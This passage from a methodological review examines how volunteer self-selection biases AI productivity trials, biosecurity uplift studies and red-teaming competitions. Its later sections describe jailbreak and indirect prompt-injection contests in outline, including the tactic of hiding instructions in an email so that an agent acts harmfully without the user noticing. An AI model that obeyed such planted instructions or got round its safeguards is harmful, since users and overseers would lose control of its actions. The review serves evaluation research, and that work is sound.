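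TFD then tried to estimate how much selection could matter by supposing that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing. For the missing tasks, TFD added 7 percentage points, the difference between the 12% and 5% estimates, to the overall saving of 6%. This gives 13%, and the average of 6% and 13% is 9.5%. For the missing developers, TFD started from the top developer's 25% saving and made the same adjustment for tasks, which gives an average of 28.5%. Averaging the two results gives 19% with these rounded figures, and TFD reports about 20%.

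The calculation assumes that the missing developers and tasks resemble the most favourable cases among those present. There are no data on the missing ones, so, as TFD says, this is not a correction. TFD chose generous assumptions deliberately, and one is probably too generous. Up to half of developers kept back some tasks, but that does not mean that half of all tasks are missing. However, the missing developers could gain more than the best participant did, so 20% is not an upper limit. The man who expected to finish a 20-hour task in 2 hours was predicting a saving of 90%.

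The size of the self-selection bias depends on how much work is assumed to be missing and how much time AI is assumed to save on it. Suppose AI saves 6% of the time on observed work and all tasks take equally long without AI. For the true overall saving to be 20%, AI would need to save 34% of the time on the missing work if that work made up half of the total, or 62% if it made up a quarter.

### METR's later work

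METR said in February 2026 that it was considering several new designs, including shorter and more intensive experiments and fixed tasks. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a running list of its research updates, included no third trial of this kind. It did include a study of 5,305 transcripts from METR staff using Claude Code, which aimed to put an upper bound on productivity gains. Transcripts cover only work that people chose to give to an agent, so their selection problem is nearly the opposite of the experiment's.

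In November 2026, METR published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR used internal performance data, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

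No employee had to give up AI for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so it avoids the problem that spoiled the second experiment. But it has no randomized comparison, and it measures the progress of a whole company rather than the time a developer takes to finish a task. Outsiders also cannot fully check it because, as METR explains, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

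METR returned to randomization in a pilot published on 30 November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Each participant had eight hours of working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (training an existing AI model further). METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

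Because the task was fixed, participants could not withhold tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. People still chose whether to take part, and some might refuse if they risked getting the older model, but they had much less to lose than the developers in the earlier experiments. But the pilot compares one model with another, so it cannot show how much time either saves over working without AI.

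## Volunteers as stand-ins for attackers in misuse trials

Researchers who study misuse cannot recruit would-be attackers the way METR could invite the developers it wanted to study, so they recruit students, employees or professionals instead. Paskov and colleagues call these groups "proxy populations". Seven of the 16 studies their interviewees discussed were at least partly about how much AI could help an attacker in the worst case.

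According to the interviewees, proxies differ from real attackers in their motives, incentives and constraints, so a result depends on how well the pay, tasks and instructions imitate an attacker's situation. Researchers also use proxies because of cost, even when the target population is easy to find. One researcher who wanted to study practising lawyers used law students instead because lawyers' time was too expensive. Some teams also accepted a less representative sample to get participants who would give consistent results or stay to the end.

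With V again standing for the average effect among volunteers, let Q be the average in the whole proxy population (all novices in a city, say) and A the average among attackers. The error is

V − A = (V − Q) + (Q − A)

A trial that uses volunteers to estimate how much AI helps attackers can be wrong in two ways. The volunteers may differ from the population they were recruited from, which is self-selection bias, and that population may differ from attackers. Better recruitment reduces only the first error. Suppose AI raises the success rate of volunteers by 8 percentage points, of all novices in the city by 5 and of attackers by 10. The trial's estimate is then 2 points too low. If every novice took part, the estimate would be 5 points too low, because self-selection bias had been offsetting part of the second error.

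### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports what was then the largest trial of AI help with hands-on laboratory work. Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025 and randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus, with safe substitutes for anything dangerous.

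Active Site advertised for participants at Boston-area universities, on social media and recruitment platforms, and at community events. Applicants could have no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and had to be free for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. That schedule suits students on their summer break, and 81% of the participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields. Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment, and it paid participants by the hour with a bonus for completing the protocol.

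These conditions would keep out people with full-time jobs and people unwilling to risk eight weeks of work without AI. They may also have favoured able people. The 127 participants who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, one standard deviation above the norm of 100. However, Active Site gave the test at the end of the trial, and many of those who had dropped out did not take it, so the starting group's average may have been lower.

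Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site had planned for completion rates of about 40% and 19%, respectively. With so few completions, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success somewhat or more than doubled it. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish. The AI models tested are now well over a year old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

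### Counting only those who kept attending

Cell culture was the task that showed the clearest sign of a benefit. Hong and colleagues analysed it first for everyone they had assigned and then for those with full attendance, which meant attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions or succeeding at all five tasks before the end. The last row of the table shows the difference between the first two rows.

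| Participants | Success with AI | Success without AI | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Full attendance | 51 of 64 (80%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |
| Everyone else | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 0.92 | – |

The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large in favour of AI if AI made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05, so dropping 25 people turned a non-significant result into a significant one, though the estimated ratio barely changed. Both P values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI, and would roughly double in a two-sided test. Hong and colleagues also did not adjust for testing several tasks.

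The comparison among those with full attendance is open to selection bias because people decide whether to keep coming after they know which group they are in, and AI could influence that decision. Suppose each group has 100 people, AI has no effect on success, and 50 people in each group would succeed. In the AI group, 20 people who would have failed get discouraged and leave. In the control group, 10 who would have failed leave, along with 10 who would have succeeded but are tired of working without AI. Among those who stay, 50 of 80 succeed with AI (62.5%) and 40 of 80 succeed without it (50%). AI appears to add 12.5 percentage points, even though equal numbers left each group.

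It is not very reassuring that 64 people remained in each of Active Site's groups. Hong and colleagues planned the analysis of these participants in advance, and a committee that did not know who was in which group decided who qualified. These precautions stop researchers from choosing whichever comparison looks best, but they do not stop participants from selecting themselves, so the result for everyone assigned is safer to rely on.

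Participants also chose which tasks to attempt and when, although some tasks opened only later in the trial or after participants had passed others. If AI makes a task look approachable, people with AI may spend more time on it and succeed more often partly for that reason. Comparing everyone assigned to each group still gives the effect of AI access in this trial, but, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, it does not isolate how much AI helps with a particular task. Comparing only those who attempted a task would be worse, because people with AI were more likely to start tasks, and those who did may include weaker participants who would not have tried without it.

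### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The study, by the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, gave 57 biology novices questions and coding problems to solve on a computer. Novices with AI were reportedly 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. This figure appears to be an odds ratio, since the interval given for it (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, roughly 3.4 times as high.

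The two cohorts had different designs. In one, ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it, in a fixed order. As in METR's experiments, this cancels out most differences in ability. But participants could tell which condition came next and picked their tasks from a shared spreadsheet, so they could have saved suitable questions for their AI sessions. A rule limited this by sending them to whichever set of questions had the fewest completed tasks. Anything they learned while using AI could also have helped them on later tasks without it, which would make the measured effect too small.

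The other 47 people had STEM backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long coding task, and the researchers randomly assigned both the task and whether the participant could use AI. This avoids carry-over between conditions, but participants are no longer compared with themselves, so differences in ability don't cancel out, and each task had only about 15 people.

The ten people in the first cohort supplied the results for six of the eight sets of tasks, so the overall figure depends heavily on how typical they are.

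The participants were novices in biology, but some in both cohorts had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts, and the sample included expert red-teamers. This matters for one of the study's more alarming findings, that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. People who have tested models before probably find that easier than most novices would.

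The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this result with Active Site's and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is plausible, but the two studies also differed in their participants, pay, time limits and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of task type. The review also cites two earlier tests of digital or planning tasks, one by OpenAI with 100 participants and one by RAND, that found no statistically significant uplift.

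### Laboratory employees, penetration testers and system cards

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, one participant without AI and three with it completed the procedure. After a second attempt, the totals were three without AI and four with it. A chemical test confirmed the intended product for two participants without AI and three with it.

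In groups of five, one person changes the success rate by 20 percentage points, so these results are compatible with a large benefit or with none. Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, which probably made the control group more successful than an isolated attacker would be. Romero-Severson and colleagues think a representative sample is probably impossible for such studies. They note that pay could imitate an attacker's motivation but also attract people who care mainly about the money. They advise recording participants' characteristics in detail and concentrating on how AI helps or fails to help.

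Cybersecurity offers closer stand-ins, because penetration testers break into computer systems for a living, with the owners' permission. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) publicly recruited 40 of them and paired people with similar experience. They randomly chose one person in each pair to use an AI coding agent and gave everyone eight hours to attack the same test network. The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, though the highest individual score came from someone working without AI. Thirteen of the 20 testers with AI found weaknesses in the internal part of the network, compared with three of the 20 without it.

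Yu and colleagues' volunteers still differed from attackers. Each received a flat 1,000 yuan on completion, so they earned nothing extra for finding more weaknesses. In a separate survey of 167 people with experience of such testing, 95% had used AI for it in the previous year. The control group may therefore have been working without a tool they usually rely on, and might have done better if they were used to working without it. Participants were also told to leave certain systems alone, a limit attackers would not have. Fifteen people with AI and two without it broke this rule at least once.

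AI developers run their own trials and report them in system cards, often without much detail. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that it is hard to tell from these documents whether participants had a day or a week. Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 experts, but only one of the 16 who agreed to an interview worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little of the missing detail.

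Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They also note that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants. Hong and colleagues similarly note that earlier hands-on laboratory studies, including one by the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), were very small, short or both.

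Developers also run automated tests, which need no volunteers. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model (one that anyone can download), with 12 other open models on tests of biological knowledge and skills. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it adds no material threat beyond that from comparable open models. The rating does not show how much such models add to a web search. Reflection also notes that scores on one test, a set of molecular biology questions, do not establish whether the model would improve a user's experimental work.

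### From little uplift to little risk

Suppose a trial finds that AI hardly helps its volunteers. The argument that AI therefore adds little to the risk of misuse has four premises:

1. The trial gives the right answer for the people who were in it.
2. Those people resemble attackers in skill and persistence.
3. The tasks stand for the real obstacle to an attack.
4. The average effect is what matters.

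Active Site's trial was well protected against bias. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants, the staff who scored the results did not know which group they came from, and only four control participants reported using AI tools. But the trial's results are imprecise. For the three core tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from a completion rate 9.9 percentage points lower with AI to one 6.9 points higher, and a gain of 6.9 points would roughly double the rate. Hong and colleagues reply that their pooled estimate probably rules out an increase of more than 2.6 times. That addresses fears of a tenfold increase, but it does not establish that the effect is small.

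The second premise is doubtful because some attackers have been far more skilled than Active Site's novices. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, included trained scientists. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. People with some training know which questions to ask and may need help with only one or two steps.

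Volunteers can stand in for attackers only if AI has a similar effect on both groups. Most potential attackers may be novices, as the volunteers were, because novices vastly outnumber experts. Active Site's volunteers were probably more capable than most, but greater ability would raise success rates both with and without AI, so it wouldn't show that the effect of AI is similar. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied with reasoning scores, biology experience or previous AI use, though they could check this for only one task and everyone in the trial was a novice.

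The effect of persistence is harder to judge. The trial allowed 156 hours of work and no study at home, while an attacker could carry on for years. A short trial can overstate AI's effect on tasks that determined people would manage anyway, and understate it on tasks that are almost out of reach. Suppose someone without AI has a 1% chance of succeeding each day, and AI doubles it. After 30 days, 26% of people succeed without AI and 45% with it, a gap of 19 points. After 300 days, 95% succeed without AI and almost everyone does with it, so the gap is only 5 points. If the task is much harder, with a daily chance of 0.01% without AI and 0.02% with it, the gap grows from 0.3 points after 30 days to almost 3 points after 300.

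Active Site's trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not ask them to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. AI might help more with these omitted steps. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one pathway to misuse does not rule it out on others. The best counterargument is that better planning is useless to someone who cannot do the laboratory work. This holds only if every route to an attack requires the skills that the trial tested, though Romero-Severson and colleagues do regard hands-on skills as one of the main barriers for novices.

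Modest gains on separate tasks could also compound over a whole project. If a project has five independent steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 71%, a factor of 1.42, the chance of completing all five rises nearly sixfold, from 3% to 18%. Active Site's trial had too few completions to show whether gains compound like this.

One objection to the fourth premise is that an average can hide a large gain for a few people, and a few successful attackers may be enough to cause a disaster. If AI turned failure into success for one person in a hundred, a group of 77 would have only a 54% chance of including such a person. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest at least 100 people with AI access for a study of highly determined attackers, but that raises the chance only to 63%. One reply is that the expected number of successful attacks depends on attackers' average success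 rate, however unevenly AI's benefits are spread.

That answer is correct if the number of attempts stays the same, but AI may also persuade more people to try. Let n₀ and n₁ be the number of attempts without and with AI, and q₀ and q₁ the success rates. The change in the expected number of successful attacks is

n₁q₁ − n₀q₀ = n₀(q₁ − q₀) + (n₁ − n₀)q₁

A trial can estimate q₁ − q₀ at best. Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack, each with a 1% chance of success, for an expected 0.1 successes. If AI leaves the success rate at 1% but leads 30 people to try, the expected number triples to 0.3. A trial that pays everyone to attempt the tasks would find no uplift. Active Site's participants with AI started more tasks, which hints that this could happen, although deciding to start a task in a paid trial is very different from deciding to attack people.

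### From large uplift to high risk

The opposite inference depends on the same four premises. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, most participants in the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues say this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to keep trying without AI. If they gave up early when they had only the internet, the measured effect would be too large. However, the models alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so AI clearly gave participants access to better answers than they could find themselves. Low effort might explain part of the effect, but probably not all.

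Volunteers who have tested models before may also gain more from AI than an attacker would. But attackers can practise, and since the participants often did worse than the models alone, a practised attacker might gain even more than they did. This argument is weaker when success depends on the user's own expertise. Yu and colleagues also ran their AI agent without a human. It found many weaknesses but never got into the internal network, while most testers with AI did. An attacker with no skills to add might have got stuck where the agent did, so large uplift among professionals does not imply large uplift among amateurs.

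Success at answering biology questions may not carry over to the laboratory. Active Site's trial detected no increase in completed work, although its participants used models from the same generation as those in the Scale AI and SecureBio study. Cybersecurity tests are closer to the real task, because breaking into a test network is much like breaking into a real one, though it may be easier or harder. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who was working on a cybersecurity study, worried about this and asked "who cares about the uplift" if the tasks are unrealistic.

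Finally, even with a large average effect, an attack can remain very unlikely to succeed. If AI raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from one in a million to four in a million, success becomes four times as likely, but almost every attempt still fails. The increase could still matter if a success would do enormous harm. If it would kill a million people, the increase adds three expected deaths per attempt. The overall risk also depends on how many people try and how much harm a success would do, and an uplift trial measures neither.

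## Who joins red-team exercises and what their results can show

Like misuse trials, red-team exercises rely on volunteers to stand in for attackers. People use the results to judge whether a model has any weakness, how often attacks on it succeed, and how it ranks against other models. Self-selection affects each of these judgments differently.

Suppose 5% of real attackers are experts and the rest are novices, but half the people who enter a competition are experts. Everyone makes the same number of attempts. The table shows the share of attempts that succeed.

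| Model | Novices | Experts | Attackers (5% experts) | Competition (50% experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 30% | 2.45% | 15.5% |
| B | 5% | 20% | 5.75% | 12.5% |

The extra experts make the competition better at finding weaknesses, because they are more likely to break either model. But they also raise the measured success rate to more than six times the rate among attackers for model A, and more than twice that rate for model B. The competition therefore makes A look weaker than B, although attackers succeed more often against B. Recruiting the most skilled people is right for finding weaknesses but wrong for estimating how often attackers succeed. It works for comparing models only if the model that best resists experts also best resists attackers in general.

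In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that a success rate is an estimate and that researchers often fail to say what it estimates. A proper definition of the rate states what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue and under what conditions they work. They liken careless use of these rates to a medical study that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working on each try. One exercise might count every try and report 1%, while another might give the attack 50 tries, count it as successful if any try works, and report about 40%.

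### Finding a weakness and failing to find one

One success by any participant shows that a model has a weakness, but a failure to break it is harder to interpret. If a share q of participants could succeed, and everyone who could succeed does, the chance that at least one of n participants succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1% of attackers could break a model and 300 attackers are recruited at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. But if the capable attackers are only a tenth as likely to join as the others, they make up about 0.1% of participants, and the chance that anyone succeeds falls to 26%. The most likely result is then that all 300 participants fail, even though 1% of attackers could break the model.

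The same formula gives an upper limit on the share who could succeed when nobody does. If more than 1% of participants could break the model, the chance of seeing no success among 300 would be below 5%, so the limit is about 1%. (For n participants, the limit is roughly 3/n.) This limit applies to attackers only if the 300 are a random sample of them, and people who enter a competition are at best a sample of the people who would enter one. If capable attackers are a tenth as likely to join as others, a limit of 1% among participants becomes about 9% among attackers. If they are ten times as likely to join, it becomes about 0.1%. If they never join, the exercise sets no limit.

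When participants fail, organizers who recruited for skill can therefore be more reassured than organizers who recruited at random, but only if they know how strongly they selected for the skills attackers have. Nobody has measured how strong that selection was in any of the exercises below.

### Whom Anthropic recruited

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a programme in which Anthropic tested new safeguards for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works on nearly every question in a dangerous field. Anthropic set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report.

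Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, all but six of them through its public application system. An AI model, Claude 3 Opus, scored applicants' written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted applicants with high scores. Most of those invited had tried to jailbreak models before, and some looked for software flaws full-time.

No report answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. If all 405 people had tried, the formula would put the limit at 0.7% of people like them. But Sharma and colleagues estimate that only 183 were active, which raises the limit to 1.6%. They also acknowledge that the group represented only some possible adversaries.

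The count of zero depends on excluding one report that at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The attack relied on a fault in how Anthropic had set up the system, which let some text through after the safeguards had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues left the report out because they were testing the safeguards themselves. That is reasonable, but an attacker would not care which part had failed, and the exercise did find a serious weakness in the system as it was running.

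Screening for ethics excludes the applicants whose motives are most like an attacker's. Anthropic had good reason to screen, since it explained the system's design to participants and told them which of their answers had passed. The screen makes the result too reassuring only if the people it kept out would have been better at breaking the system than those it admitted. Some might have been, because criminals may know methods that honest people do not. But a dishonest applicant could write what Anthropic hoped to read, so the screen may mostly have removed candid or careless people. Selecting for skill and effort makes the result less reassuring, and the net effect of the two kinds of selection is unknown.

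Some capable people would not have applied, because someone with a working jailbreak might earn more by using it or selling it elsewhere. Anthropic paid about $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or roughly $20 an hour, while METR paid its developers $50 an hour in late 2025. Because most of the money depended on results, the offer would have appealed most to people who were confident of success or enjoyed the challenge. Participants also earned their reward once an answer reached half the detail of an unrestricted model's, so they had little reason to seek more detail.

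### Why success rates per attempt mislead

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse a much larger public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model, which shows that all 13 were vulnerable.

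It is much harder to say how often attacks succeed. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), participants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email, and tried to make it do something harmful without the user noticing. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 464 participants, 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, so 3.2% of attempts succeeded. But participants could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it for judging, and they made only 67,634 submissions. The success rate per submission was 12.8%, and neither figure is the chance that a given attacker would succeed.

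The success rate per attempt also depends on how long unsuccessful people keep trying. Suppose 100 people attack a model. Ten succeed on their tenth attempt and stop, while the other 90 make 50 attempts each and fail. That is 10 successes in 4,600 attempts, or 0.2%. If the 90 give up after five attempts instead, there are 10 successes in 550 attempts, or 1.8%. The second rate is more than eight times the first, even though the model, the participants' abilities and the share of people who succeed (10%) are the same.

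Participants who make the most attempts have the most influence on the overall success rate. If one person makes 900 attempts and succeeds in 10% of them, while 50 others make two attempts each and always fail, the overall rate is 9%, even though only one of the 51 people ever succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results.

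In the UK AISI and Gray Swan challenge of spring 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, the ten leading participants achieved between 835 and 924 distinct successes each (Gray Swan, 2025). They made up about 0.5% of the almost 2,000 participants but accounted for at least 14% of the roughly 62,000 successes. The top five all had exactly 924, which suggests that no further successes were available to them.

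Concentration also makes the estimates less precise than they look. For agents that use software tools, Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82%, with a confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval this narrow is what one would get by treating every attempt as independent, but attempts by the same person tend to succeed or fail together. If each person makes m attempts and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

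1 + (m − 1)ρ

The average participant in the whole competition made 585 attempts. If attempts by the same participant have a correlation of only 0.05, the variance is about 30 times as large as it would be for independent attempts, and the confidence interval should be about 5.5 times as wide. Even a correct interval would account for chance variation but not for the error from self-selection.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their attack success rates as measures of security in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, information that real attackers often would not have. The researchers therefore call the rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That description is fair for attackers with the participants' skills, but a more skilled group could succeed more often.

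Whom researchers count matters just as much when they report success rates. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest held by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one of the 11 tasks, 74 solved the hardest task, and 72 solved all of them. The table shows how the success rate on the hardest task depends on which group is used as the denominator.

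| Group | Number | Share who solved the hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 504 | 15% |
| Solved at least one task | 217 | 34% |
| Started the hardest task | 170 | 44% |

Bozdemir and colleagues define "active" players as those who solved at least one task, which leaves out everyone who tried but solved nothing. This explains why 98% of active players solved the easiest task. The figure for everyone who registered was 42%, and the true rate among people who seriously tried lies somewhere between the two.

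They describe players as split between a third who solved everything and many who solved little. But the median active player solved 10 of the 11 tasks. The largest group with little success was the 287 people who registered and solved nothing, some of whom may never have started.

The measured success rate of a known attack depends much less on who takes part, because anyone can repeat the input and check. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a red-team event at the DEF CON hacking conference in which participants had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad output, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. But the chance that an attacker succeeds also depends on how many attackers would think of the attack.

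### Ranking models when participants choose their targets

A red-team exercise can rank models correctly even if its success rates are all inaccurate. If participants succeed twice as often as real attackers would against every model, the order of the models stays the same. The ranking becomes unreliable when different people test different models, or when the tasks differ between models.

Suppose attacks on easy targets succeed 10% of the time against model A and 12% against model B, and attacks on hard targets succeed 1% of the time against A and 2% against B. Model A is safer on both kinds of target. But if participants aim 80% of their attempts against A at easy targets and only 20% of their attempts against B, the overall success rates are 8.2% for A and 4% for B, which makes A look about twice as vulnerable.

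To guard against this, Dziemian and colleagues gave each model a random false name for each participant, and the model that appeared first was effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often on the models with more attackers. These precautions stop people from targeting a model because of its reputation, but not from moving to a model once they notice that it is easy to break, or from trying different scenarios on different models.

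A second test removes most of the effect of participants choosing which models to attack. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models, skipping image-based attacks on models that could not process images.

| Model | Success rate in the competition | Success rate when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model both times. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the weakest in the competition, but two models did worse in the rerun, Qwen3 VL 235B at 53% and Nova 1 Premier at 51%. The results therefore support the first-place ranking better than the last-place one. Some self-selection remains in the rerun because it uses the attacks these participants chose to develop, most of which came from breaking the less robust models.

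Timing can also distort a ranking of models. In the UK AISI and Gray Swan challenge, people attacked 22 models over a month, but the organizers added OpenAI's o3 near the end. It faced about 14,000 attempts, while one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet faced about 110,000. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the challenge, notes that the late start may have inflated the 2.5% success rate of attacks on o3. By then the remaining participants had had weeks to practise, and less successful participants may have left.

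### Which harms participants find

The people who take part also influence which weaknesses an exercise finds. At the 2023 DEF CON red-team event, some 2,200 people, from children to security professionals, tested models from nine companies and organizations. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that participants could choose their own challenges. Carlos Moreno, who led a cultural organization in Oklahoma, asked a model about a figure from the state's early history, and the model left out his role in passing racist laws. Andreas Haupt, a native German speaker, found that models were more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German than in English. Even a highly skilled group would probably have missed both problems if it had included no one from Oklahoma and no German speakers.

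Experience in one kind of hacking may not carry over to red-teaming AI models. One participant with 20 years of experience in hacking contests told CyberScoop that he struggled, while an 11-year-old said he had broken about seven models.

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, argue that company employees have similar blind spots. They cite social media companies, which at first relied on their own staff to decide what was harmful and often underestimated harms to women and minorities. When OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, most came from cybersecurity or from "trust and safety", the field that deals with abuse of online services. The argument rests on an analogy, with no measurement of how many harms such groups miss, but the examples from DEF CON make it plausible.

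Prizes also influence what participants look for. The UK AISI and Gray Swan challenge rewarded people for the number of distinct successes, for speed and for being the first to break a particular model in a particular way. This encouraged participants to cover the 44 harmful behaviours on the organizers' list, but they earned nothing for finding others. A contest that paid only for the most serious weakness would probably attract different people and produce fewer but deeper findings.

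In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which used human red-teamers. Some of these exercises required no expertise, while others recruited licensed professionals. Pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of work by security experts, and some organizers also appealed to people's wish to make AI safer. Participants had between half an hour and two weeks to do the work.

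Feffer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which AI models carried out the attacks, so nobody chose whether to take part or what to work on. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. The findings of an exercise therefore depend on what the organizers ask for, even without self-selection. Feffer and colleagues write that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that participants were not told to look for.

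### The case for and against open competitions

The best argument for open competitions is that if a volunteer makes a model do something harmful, and the judging is sound, the weakness is real regardless of how the volunteers were selected. Organizers want a group with a high share of enthusiasts and experts, because its members will look harder for weaknesses than a random sample would. CAISI adds that people can adapt their attacks to each model's defences, as real adversaries do, while fixed tests soon go out of date.

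The number of participants also matters. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop that a company cannot do red-teaming at scale on its own and needs people from different backgrounds. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed supports his view. One participant contributed all 63 attacks in a near-identical family that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models. If one in 464 potential participants could have found this family, a team of 50 people drawn from the same pool would miss it 90% of the time, while a competition with 464 people would miss it 37% of the time.

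A 37% chance of missing such a widespread weakness is still high, so even a large competition gives limited reassurance when it finds nothing. The people most likely to know of other weaknesses may also have the least reason to enter. In both Gray Swan competitions, prize money averaged about $86 per participant, though a few people won thousands. Someone who could profit from keeping a weakness secret is unlikely to reveal it for that amount. The success rates look precise enough to quote and compare, so a buyer could easily take a rate of 0.5% to mean that one attack in 200 will succeed in real use.

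These objections are strong against using competitions to certify that a model is safe or to estimate how often attackers will succeed, but they do little to weaken the case for using competitions to find flaws. Smaller expert teams are also self-selected, since their members chose the job. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees may not be free to report their findings publicly.

Human volunteers may also no longer be the strongest attackers available. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the same tasks as the human teams in a university hacking contest. The best agent, working without human help, would have come second. The tasks were general security puzzles rather than attacks on AI models, but organizers who rely only on people may underestimate what an attacker with a good AI agent could do.

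Open competitions are now held regularly. Reflection lists six rounds of Gray Swan's competition between late 2025 and August 2026, followed by a larger public contest that Reflection is co-sponsoring. Frequent rounds keep the results up to date, but they let the same people return with more practice. The success rate may therefore rise from one round to the next because participants have improved, even if the models are no easier to break.

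## Evidence on who volunteers, and whether it changes the results

People who volunteer for studies differ from other people in many ways, but these differences bias a trial's estimate only if AI also affects volunteers differently. Researchers have compared volunteers with non-volunteers for decades, but they have much less often tested whether treatments affect the two groups differently, and rarely for AI.

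### How volunteers differ from other people

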